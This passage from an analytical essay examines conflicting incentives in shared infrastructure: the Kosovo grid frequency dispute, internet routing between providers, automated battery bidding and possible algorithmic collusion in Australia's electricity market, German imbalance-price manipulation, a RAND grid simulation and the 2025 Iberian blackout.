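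EMS said that KOSTT stopped on 3 March under pressure from the relevant institutions. The deviation returned on 6 July. This time a compensation programme started automatically when the clocks had drifted by more than 60 seconds. It limited the drift, but correcting the clocks means running the grid slightly above its normal frequency, which takes extra energy that somebody has to supply. ENTSO-E said that the underlying dispute was unresolved and that sanctions were possible, particularly against Serbia.

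The longer-term settlement ended EMS's responsibility for shortfalls in Kosovo. ANSA had mentioned the possibility of KOSTT connecting to the continental system in its own right, which the political dispute was holding up. KOSTT's connection agreement took effect in December 2020, and Kosovo became a control area separate from Serbia's. From then on, a shortfall in Kosovo would appear in Kosovo's own error. The agreement could not by itself make anyone in the north pay for electricity. The bill for the original 113 GWh was a separate matter, which ENTSO-E had left open in March 2018.

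On the four-question test, this was a mixed-motive interaction:

1. The costs fell on separate accounts. KOSTT, EMS and the operators of two dozen other countries each had their own.
2. KOSTT gained by not buying power for customers who didn't pay, and EMS gained by not buying it on KOSTT's behalf. Other countries' generators supplied the difference.
3. A single owner of the whole grid would have faced the same unpaid bills. But it would have had no reason to let frequency sag for seven weeks while two of its departments argued over the cost. It would have scheduled another 94 megawatts from whichever power station was cheapest.
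4. A rule already required the area to balance itself. It did not remove the gain, because nobody enforced it quickly enough and it was unclear who would have to compensate the others.

Poor communication does not convincingly explain the problem. EMS said it was constantly in touch with the other organisations, and the problem came back four months after everyone knew its cause.

The conflict differed somewhat from the prisoner's dilemma in the two-area example, though. Both areas had to act there, whereas here one purchase by either operator would have covered the whole shortfall. Because most of the damage fell on third parties, neither operator bought the energy. At an illustrative price of €50 per megawatt-hour, the missing energy was worth about €5.7 million. Divided equally among the other 24 countries, that is roughly €235,000 each, which may have been too little for any one of them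 to force an early resolution.

An engineer could object that this was a political dispute and that no controller chose anything, and would be right about the cause. ENTSO-E blamed the disagreement between the Serbian and Kosovar authorities and asked governments to resolve it. A better control algorithm would not have produced the money for the missing power, and operators who adjusted every power station by hand could have had the same dispute.

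The interaction could still have involved conflicting interests because, as with sealed bids, the owners can have the motives while the equipment carries out the result. Control systems in the rest of Europe worked as intended, which kept the grid stable enough for the dispute to continue. The objection is stronger against using the case as a forecast. ENTSO-E called the deviation unprecedented, and it took a disputed border, unpaid bills and an unclear duty to produce it. The episode is good evidence that neighbouring areas can face a mixed-motive problem when their rules fail, but not that they often do.

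### Routing between internet providers

Internet providers also share a network without a common owner, but they have no equivalent of the area control error to determine which provider is responsible for carrying which traffic. Routers at the edge of each provider's network use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which destinations they can reach and through which other networks. Each router then picks a route automatically, following its owner's policy. BGP lets owners rank routes however they like, and they often consider cost.

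Large providers usually connect to each other in several cities. Suppose a customer of provider X in New York sends data to a customer of provider Y in Los Angeles. X can hand the data to Y in New York and let Y carry it across the country, or X can carry it most of the way itself. Handing it over at the nearest connection is called early-exit or hot-potato routing, and it is often the default because it uses the least of the sending provider's network.

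Early exit can be wasteful when Y's path across the country is longer or busier than X's. If an early handover costs X €1 and Y €9, while a late one costs X €4 and Y €2, the late handover saves €4 overall but costs X €3 more. Suppose Y also sends the same amount of data the other way, with the costs reversed. Each provider's total cost is then as follows.

| | Y hands over late | Y hands over early |
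|---|---|---|
| X hands over late | X −€6, Y −€6 | X −€13, Y −€3 |
| X hands over early | X −€3, Y −€13 | X −€10, Y −€10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Y does, X saves €3 by handing over early, and both end up paying €10 when they could have paid €6. Some large providers will exchange traffic for free only with networks that send them about as much as they receive. In this example, such a rule would equalise the burden but not reduce it.

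But early exit is not always selfish. X usually doesn't know which of Y's lines are long or congested, so it may hand data over in a city that is inconvenient for Y even when it is willing to help. Y can use an optional BGP field to indicate where it prefers to receive traffic, but X is free to ignore it.

Routing policies can also conflict so badly that the routers never settle on a set of routes. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong analysed this in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (2002). In their model, each network ranks the paths it is willing to use to reach a given destination. A path is available only if the next network along it is currently using the rest of that path. An outcome is stable when every network is using the highest-ranked path available to it.

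Three networks are enough to make this impossible. Each has a direct path to the destination, but network 1 would rather go through network 2, network 2 through network 3, and network 3 through network 1. None of them accepts a path through more than one other network. Suppose that network 1 uses its direct path. Then:

1. Network 3 gets its favourite path, through network 1.
2. Network 3 is no longer using its direct path, so network 2 cannot go through it and has to go direct.
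3. Since network 2 is going direct, network 1 can now have its favourite path, through network 2, and it switches.
4. Network 3 loses its path through network 1 and goes direct, which lets network 2 switch to going through network 3.
5. Network 1 loses its path through network 2 and goes back to its direct path, where it began.

The three networks repeat the same cycle of route changes, even though each voluntary switch improves the route of the network that makes it. This could not happen in a potential game. Griffin and colleagues show that deciding whether a given set of policies has any stable outcome is computationally very hard in general. They also identify a circular pattern of preferences, which they call a dispute wheel. If a set of policies contains no dispute wheel, the routers will settle on a single stable outcome.

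With only two networks, the problem is milder. If each ranks the path through the other above its own direct path, there are two stable outcomes. In each, one network gets its preferred path and the other has to go direct. Which network gets its preferred path can depend on whose message arrives first. If the rankings reflect something the owners care about, their interests partly conflict, as they do over the repair month. But a technician's typing error could create the same rankings, and the routers would behave the same way.

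Commercial incentives seem to prevent more routing instability than they cause. A provider earns money on traffic it sends to a paying customer, so it has a reason to prefer routes through customers. It has no reason to carry traffic between two networks that don't pay it. *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (Gao and Rexford, 2001) showed that routers always settle on stable routes if every provider prefers customer routes and refuses this unpaid traffic, and no network is indirectly its own customer. The companies have separate interests, but those interests happen to lead them to rank routes in compatible ways.

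Stable routes can still be wasteful, and *Negotiation-Based Routing Between Neighboring ISPs* (Mahajan, Wetherall and Anderson, 2005) examines how much providers could gain by bargaining over them. Two neighbouring providers each score the cities where they could hand over the traffic they exchange. They use a coarse scale, relative to the default, so neither has to reveal its costs or network layout. They then choose routes together, and a provider that accepts a worse route for one flow can gain on another, so neither has to pay the other. In the example above, X would accept a late handover that costs it €3 because Y's late handover saves X €7.

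In simulations using measured maps of more than 60 providers' networks, negotiated routes came close to the best that a planner with complete information about both networks could have found. Both providers also did better than when they routed independently. This matters because the best plan for a pair can leave one provider worse off, and that provider would then have no reason to agree to it.

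These results come from a 2005 simulation, not a trial on live networks. Since then, large content companies have built their own networks and connected them directly to many access providers, so the traffic between two networks is often heavily unbalanced. A provider that mostly receives data has fewer concessions to trade and may want money instead.

The gain from negotiation may also have two sources: each provider learns which handovers are expensive for its neighbour, and the two exchange concessions that neither would make alone. Engineers could separate these effects by having the providers share their preferences without making any agreement. If X then moved its handovers to suit Y at no cost to itself, the earlier waste came from ignorance. If X kept handing data over early to save itself €3, knowing that this cost Y €7, the cause was a conflict of interest.

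## Software that bids for market participants

Market participants are firms that buy or sell on an infrastructure market, such as generators, traders and battery owners. They are the clearest candidates for conflicting objectives because each firm's software is openly meant to make money for its owner. But these objectives don't necessarily conflict, because when prices are right, an owner can earn the most by doing what the grid needs.

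### From a bid to physical output

In AEMC's *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, staff of the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the rules of Australia's National Electricity Market, explain how bids become electricity:

1. The night before, each generator chooses ten prices for the coming day.
2. It offers a quantity of power at each price. During the day it can move quantities from one price to another (rebidding) until almost the moment of the calculation.
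3. Every five minutes, the market operator, AEMO, stacks the offers from cheapest to most expensive until they cover the demand it forecasts. It also has to respect the limits of the power lines and of safe operation.
4. The last offer it needs sets the price for the region. Every generator whose offer AEMO accepts receives this price, even if it bid less.
5. AEMO instructs each generator how much to produce.

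A battery has ten bid prices for discharging and ten more for charging. Its software never controls the grid directly, but AEMO's instruction to the battery depends heavily on the bid.

The Australian Energy Regulator (AER), which enforces the market's rules, uses the term auto-bidding for algorithms that decide some part of a bid, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. According to the AER's compliance bulletin *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services* (2026), such software now makes the vast majority of rebids for batteries and renewable generators. Batteries rebid often because they hold little energy. A battery that sells a megawatt-hour at five o'clock can't sell it at seven, so its main cost is the later revenue it gives up, which changes with every new price forecast. Rebids rose from 5.4 million in 2020 to 73 million in 2025,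 according to the AER's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026).

Fluence's Mosaic software supports 11 gigawatts of Australian wind, solar and battery capacity. In a submission to the Australian government, Fluence (2026) said that machine learning forecasts prices and an optimiser then plans bids within the market's rules, the battery's physical limits and the owner's instructions. The owner chooses which prices to offer and how much risk to accept, and its traders can replace the software's bids with their own. Tesla (2026) describes its Autobidder software similarly. Fluence does not trade in the market itself, so the profit the optimiser calculates is the battery owner's.

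Some of this software may not count as a controller, because a person could in principle approve every bid. At 200,000 rebids a day, that is implausible for most bids. Fluence says each battery has at least one trader on shift around the clock. AEMC staff had heard that some companies with auto-bidders leave nobody on duty overnight, which would break the market's rules. In its bulletin, the AER treats software as a higher risk if it sends bids to AEMO without giving the owner a chance to check them.

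### When profit serves the grid

An invented example shows why a battery owner's pursuit of profit can be harmless. Five power sources offer their output at cost for one hour in which customers need 950 MWh. (All the prices here are in Australian dollars.)

| Source | Quantity offered (MWh) | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 400 | $0 |
| Coal | 400 | $60 |
| Battery | 100 | $90 |
| Gas | 140 | $200 |
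| Diesel | 100 | $500 |

AEMO would accept all the wind, coal and battery power and 50 MWh of gas, so gas would set the price at $200. The battery would make a profit of $110 on each MWh, or $11,000 in total. If its software instead bid just under $500, AEMO would use all the gas first and need only 10 MWh from the battery. The price would rise to almost $500, but the battery's profit would fall to about $4,100. Bidding at cost is better for the battery's owner, and it also gives customers the cheapest mix of power.

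If the battery's owner also owns the coal plant, the high bid still costs it $6,900 in battery profit, but it raises the price of 400 MWh of coal power by almost $300 per MWh, earning the owner about $120,000 more. The same software could make either bid, depending on whether its formula counts the coal plant's revenue.

The high bid costs customers $285,000. Most of this is a transfer to the owners of the power sources, and the waste is the $9,900 it costs to replace cheap battery power with gas. A company that owned every power source would also choose the high bid, so the test of joint ownership works here only if the imagined owner also pays the customers' bills, in which case it would run the battery.

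Contracts can remove the incentive to bid high. Generators often sell power in advance at a fixed price, and a higher market price then earns them nothing extra on the contracted amount. If the coal plant's owner had sold more than 377 of its 400 MWh this way, the high bid would lose it money. AEMC staff expect contracts to generally discourage price-raising, but less so over time, because persistently high market prices raise the prices of later contracts.

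Other financial holdings can have the opposite effect. Participants can buy rights to the money AEMO collects when power flows from a cheap region to an expensive one. They seem to use these rights mostly as insurance, but the AER points out that a generator owner who holds them may have less reason to generate in the expensive region, since extra supply there would narrow the price difference and reduce the payout.

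### What the Australian regulator has observed

AER found some evidence of the pattern in the coal example. In New South Wales in 2025, batteries in larger portfolios offered less power at low prices when supply was tight than standalone batteries did. To make the comparison fair, AER accounted for each region's spare capacity and the demand left after wind and solar generation. The difference suggests that ownership affects bids, but it doesn't prove that owners were trying to raise prices. A company with retail customers might hold its battery back to protect itself against a worse shortage later in the evening.

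Coal plants provide a clearer case of rebidding that raised prices. Between May and August 2024, their owners rebid for commercial reasons and drove prices in New South Wales so high that a price cap took effect from 8 to 15 May. The AER does not attribute these rebids to software. Human traders could have made them, and generators had reasons to raise prices long before bidding was automated.

AER found no sustained market power across the market, meaning that no participant had a lasting ability to push prices above competitive levels. It attributed most changes in bids to changes in costs, fuel, water or weather. However, it also found some portfolio behaviour that these conditions did not fully explain, which may have been an exercise of market power. Batteries appear to have reduced negative prices and price spikes.

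RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* is more pessimistic. It reports that the price averaged $478 per MWh in the June quarter when discharging batteries set it, nearly three times the average when gas generators did, and it treats this as a sign of market power. The figure is weak evidence of market power because batteries save their energy for the most expensive hours, so they would tend to set high prices even if they all bid at cost. It would be better to compare batteries with different owners in the same hour.

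### Selling power that did not exist

The German market is a stronger example of profit working against the grid. Each participant must balance the power it takes from the grid against the power it supplies in every 15-minute period. If it falls short, the transmission system operators make up the difference, and the participant pays them the imbalance price for each missing MWh.

On three days in June 2019, the German grid was so short of power that its operators had to use all their balancing energy for long periods and rely on help from European neighbours. Failed power stations and bad forecasts of wind and sunshine did not fully explain the shortage. Bundesnetzagentur (2020), the German energy regulator, found that Centrica, Danske Commodities, Statkraft, Energie Vertrieb Deutschland and Optimax Energy had failed to manage their balances properly. It objected to forecasts that included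 power the companies did not have, and ruled that a company may not rely on the combined balance of the German grid without considering what its own installations are producing. The findings amounted to a warning, and some of the failures could have come from carelessness, since a firm can break a balancing duty without profiting from it.

Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator, later found that two companies had manipulated the market by offering electricity on the exchange that they did not have and did not intend to buy or generate (*Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market*, 2021). They placed the offers shortly before delivery, when the exchange price was unusually high and they could predict that the imbalance price would be lower.

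Bundesnetzagentur did not give the prices in its announcement, so this example uses invented ones. A trader that sells a MWh on the exchange for €300, delivers nothing and pays an imbalance price of €100 keeps €200 without producing any electricity. The buyer still gets its power because the system operators use reserves to replace the missing electricity. Those reserves are then unavailable if a power station fails, and the trader is not charged for the added risk.

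Traders had separate accounts, and each could profit while the grid bore the risk. A single owner of the trading firm and the grid would have gained nothing by selling itself power that did not exist. Participants had a contractual duty to balance, but they could profit from the gap between the two prices by breaking it. The case passes the earlier test for a mixed-motive interaction more clearly than the missed repairs or inefficient routes did, because the regulator also found evidence of intent.

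Bundesnetzagentur examined more than 100 million pieces of data and fined Energi Danmark €200,000 for eight instances and Optimax €175,000 for seven, or €25,000 per instance in both cases. At the hypothetical profit of €200 per MWh, a trader would recover €25,000 by selling 125 MWh it did not have. The real profits may have been smaller, and a firm also risks its reputation, but a modest fine imposed two years later may do little to deter firms. The companies could still appeal when Bundesnetzagentur announced the decision.

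A change to the imbalance price addressed the incentive more directly. Germany's operators had linked this price only to exchange trades in hourly products, although participants also used 15-minute products to balance at short notice. The imbalance price could therefore lag behind the price of power in a particular quarter-hour. The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, approved a new index based mainly on 15-minute trades (*New regulation for the calculation of the electricity imbalance price*, 2020). The operators add a mark-up to this index when the whole German system is short and apply a mark-down when it has a surplus.

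If the index in the example stood at €300 and the mark-up were €50, the trader would receive €300 for power it didn't have and pay €350 for failing to deliver it. The trade would now lose €50 per MWh. Some such trades could still be profitable, since a trader might find a buyer willing to pay far more than the index. But the reform makes the profit harder to predict, and it works even on traders who don't care about the grid.

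Bundesnetzagentur did not state in its announcements whether people or software placed the offers. The case shows that the market rewarded a harmful choice, but not that any controller responded to the reward. But software could easily have made the same trade. An optimiser told to maximise revenue minus imbalance payments would sell the missing power whenever it forecast a large enough price gap, unless its designers had also required it to balance.

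### Collusion without an agreement

AEMC staff worried about a different problem, that several owners' algorithms might learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. They finished their paper in July 2024, but it did not appear until September 2025, according to WattClarity's *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper 'Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion'* (2025). Tacit collusion, unlike explicit collusion, requires no agreement or understanding between competitors, because each firm learns that its rivals will match a high price and punish a low one.

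Suppose batteries A and B each have 100 MWh to sell in one period. The price is $100 per MWh if both offer everything, and it rises by $10 for every 10 MWh that either holds back, because more expensive power stations have to fill the gap. Their revenues are as follows.

| | B offers everything | B holds back 10 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| A offers everything | A $10,000, B $10,000 | A $11,000, B $9,900 |
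| A holds back 10 MWh | A $9,900, B $11,000 | A $10,800, B $10,800 |

For the two owners, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by offering everything, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both hold back than if both offer everything. Customers are better off if neither holds back, because they pay $20,000 instead of $24,000 for the same 200 MWh. When both hold back, the batteries receive $1,600 of the extra $4,000 and the other power stations get the rest.

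This reverses the usual lesson of a social dilemma, because customers benefit when competing sellers fail to cooperate. A shared reward for the two batteries would help a single operator that had to keep its whole grid running cheaply, but here it would train them to overcharge customers.

A battery risks very little by holding back power. If A holds back and B does not, A loses $100, or one percent of its revenue. If both are holding back and A switches to offering all its power, it gains $200 once. But if B responds by offering all its power from then on, A loses $800 in each later period. AEMC staff describe a similar scheme in which every generator withholds a tenth of the power in its seven cheapest price bands.

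They give several reasons why the Australian market could be vulnerable:

- One generator's electricity is as good as another's, so price is almost all that matters.
- New power stations are expensive and slow to connect. The ten largest companies produced nearly 80 percent of the electricity in 2023.
- Most customers cannot respond quickly when prices rise.
- Since 2021, generators have competed over 288 five-minute periods a day instead of 48 half-hours, which gives them more chances to learn from each other's behaviour.
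- AEMO publishes so much data about the network that participants can work out almost exactly how much their competitors will produce for the rest of the day.

These conditions make collusion easier, but they are not evidence that it has happened. AEMC staff described a risk and gave no example of colluding algorithms in the electricity market. The evidence they cite comes from a simulation and from petrol retailing. In the simulation, published by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, competing sellers' programs learned to charge high prices without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a basic form of the trial-and-error method behind the Gathering agents. A study of German petrol stations found that margins rose 9 percent on average after stations adopted pricing algorithms, and 29 percent where there were only two stations in the local area. In Perth, petrol retailers raised their margins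 by up to 57 percent through tacit collusion, with BP leading the price increases and the others following.

Another of the examples illustrates badly designed pricing rules more than collusion. Two sellers offered the same textbook on Amazon, one at 1.27 times its competitors' average price and the other at 0.9983 times the lowest competing price. If they were responding only to each other, each round of updates would have raised the price by about 27 percent. The price eventually reached $23 million, and neither seller could have hoped to make money at that level. Fixing either rule would have helped both sellers.

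### How suppliers, analysts and consumer groups replied

Fluence denies that algorithmic collusion is happening in the Australian market and considers it unlikely in future. It mainly argues that its software forecasts prices and then optimises bids, whereas AEMC staff had in mind methods such as reinforcement learning, which might pursue profit without respecting market rules or physical limits. Fluence says such methods would be impractical for batteries.

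The distinction matters because of how the software treats the price, which is not quite the reason Fluence gives. Physical limits would not stop batteries A and B from colluding, since holding back 10 MWh breaks no limit. If the software takes the forecast price as given, it has no reason to withhold power that it could sell at a profit. If it also estimates how its own bids move the price, it may calculate that withholding is profitable, as it could be for the owner of both a battery and a coal plant. It would come closer to collusion if it learned how rivals respond over time. The phrase "forecasting and optimisation" could describe any of these approaches.

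Fluence also says that an owner who bids too high risks missing a profitable sale. That is true of A and B, since each earns $200 more in a single period by undercutting the other. But members of every cartel have a reason to cheat, and some cartels survive because their members expect to compete again in later periods.

In WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*, Declan Kelly of the energy company Flow Power gives better reasons for doubt. Battery owners have different goals and set their own limits on the software, which makes it harder for algorithms to settle on a common strategy. Some owners manage a battery alongside power stations and retail customers, while others have long-term contracts that restrict how they operate theirs, or have promised services to the network. Kelly adds that auto-bidders let small companies compete without paying for a full trading team, which weakens the large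 firms that have dominated the market. On this view, restricting the software could itself raise prices.

The suppliers disagree about whether an outsider could tell automated bids from human ones. Tesla says the volume and types of rebids already make auto-bidders clearly identifiable. Fluence says a human's rebid can look exactly like an automated one. It adds that on several days of very high prices in June 2025, many batteries rebid less often than usual and used a narrower range of prices, which it takes as a sign that traders had intervened. If so, people may have been making the decisions when withholding power would have been most profitable, and researchers could wrongly attribute those bids to the algorithms.

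In *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), the Justice and Equity Centre, a consumer advocacy group, accepts that AI agents might collude but thinks the deeper problem is large companies using one power source to raise the price for the rest of their portfolio. Batteries and algorithms may make this more common, but the companies' motive is the same whether a person or software writes the bid. The group doubts that labelling automated bids would help much, and wants the AER to be able to judge a bid in the context of everything its owner controls. That would at least catch the owner in the coal example, whose battery bid looks foolish if its other holdings are ignored.

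Both suppliers oppose special rules for automated bidding at this stage, and both have products to sell. Tesla is open to limiting automated rebids to one per five-minute period, with any further changes left to people. It otherwise wants the same rules for everyone.

Under AER's bulletin of 5 August 2026, market participants remain responsible whatever software they use. A supplier may also be liable if it is involved in a breach. AER expects companies that share a supplier to bid independently, according to their own equipment, portfolios and commercial aims. It suggests that they keep records of the instructions and thresholds behind each automated rebid, which could help an investigator determine whether a high bid came from a trader, a formula or a fault. The bulletin has no legal force. AER (2026) was also reviewing its formal guideline on rebidding, with a deadline of 30 September.

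None of this provides a reliable way to detect collusion. AEMC staff note that inspecting an algorithm's inputs may not reveal whether it can learn to collude, and that retraining it from scratch as a test would be expensive for its owner. Energy Consumers Australia has granted the University of New South Wales $185,000 to develop detection methods that use market data (*Open market monitoring project*, 2026).

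### RAND's simulation of AI-enabled operators

Better algorithms might also harm a grid without colluding. In the RAND working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated a grid on which only some operators had AI. They found that giving more operators AI could make the whole system worse off.

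The model has generators, which decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which decide how much to take for groups of customers. Each operator *i* has the payoff

*u*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ − *λ*|*M*|.

- *v*ᵢ is the operator's private result. It is a cost for a generator and a benefit for an aggregator.
- *M* is the mismatch between the power that generators produce and the power that customers and losses use up.
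- *λ* is a penalty, set high enough that every operator cares about the mismatch.

The operators' interests partly conflict. Suppose a generator can produce one more unit at a cost of 60, which reduces every operator's penalty by 100. Its operator gains 40, but every other operator gains 100 without doing anything, so each operator would rather another produced the extra unit.

The model is still a potential game. Its potential, which changes in step with the payoff of whichever operator moves, is the sum of all the private results minus a single penalty:

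*φ* = Σ*v*ᵢ − *λ*|*M*|.

In the example, the generator's extra unit raises the potential by 40, exactly what the generator gains. Tapia and colleagues use the potential as their measure of social welfare. (It is not quite the sum of the payoffs, which would count the penalty once for every operator.)

At each step of the simulation, the program picks one operator at random. Unless a communication fault has cut that operator off, it chooses a new action while the others keep theirs. The operator is more likely to choose actions with higher payoffs, but it sometimes picks a bad one. The probability of choosing action *a* is proportional to exp(*T* × *u*ᵢ(*a*)), where *u*ᵢ(*a*) is the operator's payoff and a larger *T* makes mistakes rarer.

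There is no trained AI system in the model. "AI-enabled" means that an operator has one of four advantages, which the researchers tested separately:

- It can consider every possible action, while operators without AI consider only actions close to their current one.
- It gets to act more often.
- It is half as likely to lose communication.
- It is more likely to choose the action with the highest payoff.

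They gave the advantage to between one and twelve generators and the same number of aggregators, and also tried giving it to only one of the two groups. They ran each combination 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

Only the wider choice of actions caused problems. With a few AI-enabled operators, the potential rose steadily and stayed near its highest level. With more, it rose faster, but a growing number of runs then fell to a much lower level. The approximate values are below, and figures closer to zero are better.

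| Situation | Potential |
|---|---|
| One AI-enabled operator of each type, wide choice | −15,000 |
| A few of each type, wide choice | −16,000 |
| AI-enabled operators limited to nearby actions | −970,000 |
| Level to which the failed runs fell | −4,500,000 |

Limiting all operators to nearby actions prevented the collapse but kept the system far from its best result. The system did best when a few operators could make large changes and the rest could make only small ones.

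Tapia and colleagues blame occasional bad choices. An operator with few options can make only a small mistake, which the next operator can usually correct. An operator that can choose anything may suddenly produce far too much or far too little. The next operator might be the wrong type to compensate, lack the capacity, or make another mistake. When every operator had the full range of choices, no run that settled at the low level returned to the top.

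The paper says the gap between the two levels could be the "price of anarchy", the loss that results when self-interested parties make their own decisions. But the model's mathematics suggests that the gap comes from the learning process. An operator's payoff and the potential always change together, so the potential can fall only when an operator makes a choice that also lowers its own payoff.

If one company owned every generator and aggregator and rewarded each of them with the whole potential instead of its own payoff, each operator would behave exactly as before. The new reward would include the other operators' private results, but these do not depend on what the chosen operator does next, so they would add the same amount to the score of every action it could take. Since the probabilities depend only on the differences between those scores, they would not change. The same runs would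 collapse, even though nobody's interests conflicted.

So the random choices caused the fall in welfare, not conflicting interests. Poor coordination probably made it permanent, since operators that move one at a time may be unable to escape a bad arrangement that several could leave together. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a central authority might recover the loss by moving several operators at once. They also found that the other advantages, including a better chance of picking the best action, did not cause a collapse, but they did not test that better chance together with the wider choice. Combining the two would be useful. If the collapses disappeared when operators had every option but rarely chose badly, the danger would come from unreliable choices and not from AI's broader view of the options.

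The researchers are cautious about their results. They modelled one kind of grid with one algorithm, could not fully reproduce the earlier study they built on, and expect that other learning methods might do better. Their model has no overloaded lines or cascading blackouts, and it does not check whether companies could stay solvent. RAND released the paper before formal peer review. The researchers nevertheless recommend human oversight, or limiting AI to positions where a bad decision would do little damage.

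The model also leaves out the most worrying thing about bidding software, that its owner may profit by holding back power to make it scarce. The model's generators bear costs but receive no market price, so they cannot profit this way. The owner of the battery and the coal plant can, and would have reason to hold back power even if the software never made a mistake.

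## Generators and data centres whose settings affect the whole grid

Power plants and data centres have protection equipment that disconnects them from the grid when the voltage leaves a set range. The owner or manufacturer usually chooses that range to protect the site's equipment. But a sudden disconnection disturbs the grid for everyone else, and the owner rarely pays for the disturbance. This is an externality, like the damage that area A's uncorrected shortfall does to area B, but it can happen without any bidding or trading, when a fixed-rule controller follows a setting that someone chose years earlier.

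Other settings exist to satisfy a contract or a regulation. They can do the same kind of harm if the regulation no longer suits the grid, which is part of what happened in Spain in 2025.

### Voltage and reactive power

Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, which *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains for non-engineers. On an alternating-current grid, a coil stores energy in its magnetic field and gives it back twice in every cycle. A capacitor does the same with its electric field, but it stores energy while the coil gives it back. Reactive power measures this back-and-forth flow of energy, which does no useful work. By convention, coils consume reactive power and capacitors produce it.

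Consuming reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. Voltage control means adjusting the two to keep voltage within its limits. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so every region needs its own voltage control equipment.

A heavily loaded transmission line consumes more reactive power than it produces, which lowers the voltage, while a lightly loaded line produces more than it consumes, which raises it. So if a large power plant or a large customer suddenly disconnects, the lines that served it carry less power and the voltage tends to rise.

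Conventional power stations can consume or produce reactive power smoothly because their voltage regulators constantly adjust the generators. Operators can also switch on shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage. Solar and wind plants connect through inverters, which can also control voltage if their settings allow it.

### How the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the outage affected more than 50 million people, some of whom waited 16 hours for electricity to return. European law requires an expert panel to investigate such events. The panel's briefing slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describe the outage as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive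 voltage.

In the half hour before the collapse, power flows had twice begun to oscillate. The Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and cutting exports to France. This left many lines more lightly loaded, so voltage rose but stayed within its limits. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, had also switched off some reactors while voltage was low during the oscillations.

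The rest took less than 90 seconds.

| Time | Event | Size (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | about 500 |
| | Smaller wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect, for unknown reasons | 208 |
| | Local networks draw more power, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnect | 317 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and wind and solar plants go with it | 355 |
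| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects | |

Each plant that disconnected stopped consuming reactive power and also left the lines with less to carry. Both effects pushed the voltage higher, and the higher voltage disconnected more plants. Emergency systems in both countries then cut off customers automatically, as their designers intended for a shortage of power. But the problem was too much voltage, and Bialek notes that losing those customers raised it further. (The collapse would have happened even without this.)

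### What the controllers' settings did

Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in a constant ratio to their real power. For example, a plant that consumes one megavar of reactive power for every five megawatts of real power it produces would consume 20 megavars at 100 megawatts but only 10 at 50 megawatts, regardless of the voltage. At that ratio, the 500-megawatt fall in the first minute would have removed 100 megavars of reactive consumption when the grid needed more of it.

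In Portugal, renewable plants above 1 megawatt did help control voltage. No Portuguese plant disconnected until the last seconds, when Spain's voltage rose sharply and Portugal's followed.

A Spanish rule called operating procedure 7.4 required conventional power stations to respond to voltage. Each generator had a target for reactive power and had to meet it at least 75 percent of the time. ENTSO-E's slides show that some generators fell short, though a few may have had exemptions. The slides also list two weaknesses in the rule. It did not specify how quickly a generator had to respond, and missing the target had no economic consequence.

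Sources differ on whether the 75 percent rule concerns time or quantity. Bialek writes that plants delivered less than 75 percent of the reactive power the operator demanded, which would be a shortfall in quantity. The difference matters because a rule about time allows complete failure for short periods. If compliance were measured hour by hour, a generator could miss its target for 15 minutes and still comply, which is ten times as long as the whole collapse took.

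Protection settings also contributed. Spain let its 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, against 420 in most of Europe, and required power plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. Plants could therefore disconnect at or just above the highest voltage the operator allowed. Some disconnected even earlier. The panel found overvoltage thresholds set below the required level, and some equipment disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

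Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) adds that some equipment measured voltage away from the point where the plant joins the grid. Voltage at the measuring point can be higher than on the transmission lines, so a relay might have responded correctly to what it measured while the grid's voltage was still within limits. That would fit ENTSO-E's wording, which distinguishes settings that broke the requirements from settings that merely did not suit the system's needs.

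Red Eléctrica's own equipment responded too slowly. At 12:32 about 58 percent of its shunt reactor capacity was switched on. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time, whereas France can connect about half of its reactors automatically. Red Eléctrica alone was responsible for the Spanish reactors, so a conflict of interest is not needed to explain the delay.

### Who accepts responsibility

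The panel left the question of liability to the national authorities. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists one person from Red Eléctrica and three from the CNMC, the Spanish regulator, among the panel's 49 members. Experts from Austria and Hungary led the work. The panel's account of the physics is easier to trust because organisations that blame each other agreed to it, but their membership may also have discouraged a stronger judgement about fault.

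Red Eléctrica (2026) responded that it had not failed. It counted at least nine incorrect disconnections, whereas its security rules require it to run the grid so that it survives the loss of any one element. It also cited simulations, by panel participants from outside the company, in which the blackout did not happen if the conventional generators consumed more reactive power. The simulations support its claim that the generators' shortfall mattered, but they do not rule out that other changes would also have helped. The panel's list of causes also includes the manual reactors and the wide voltage range.

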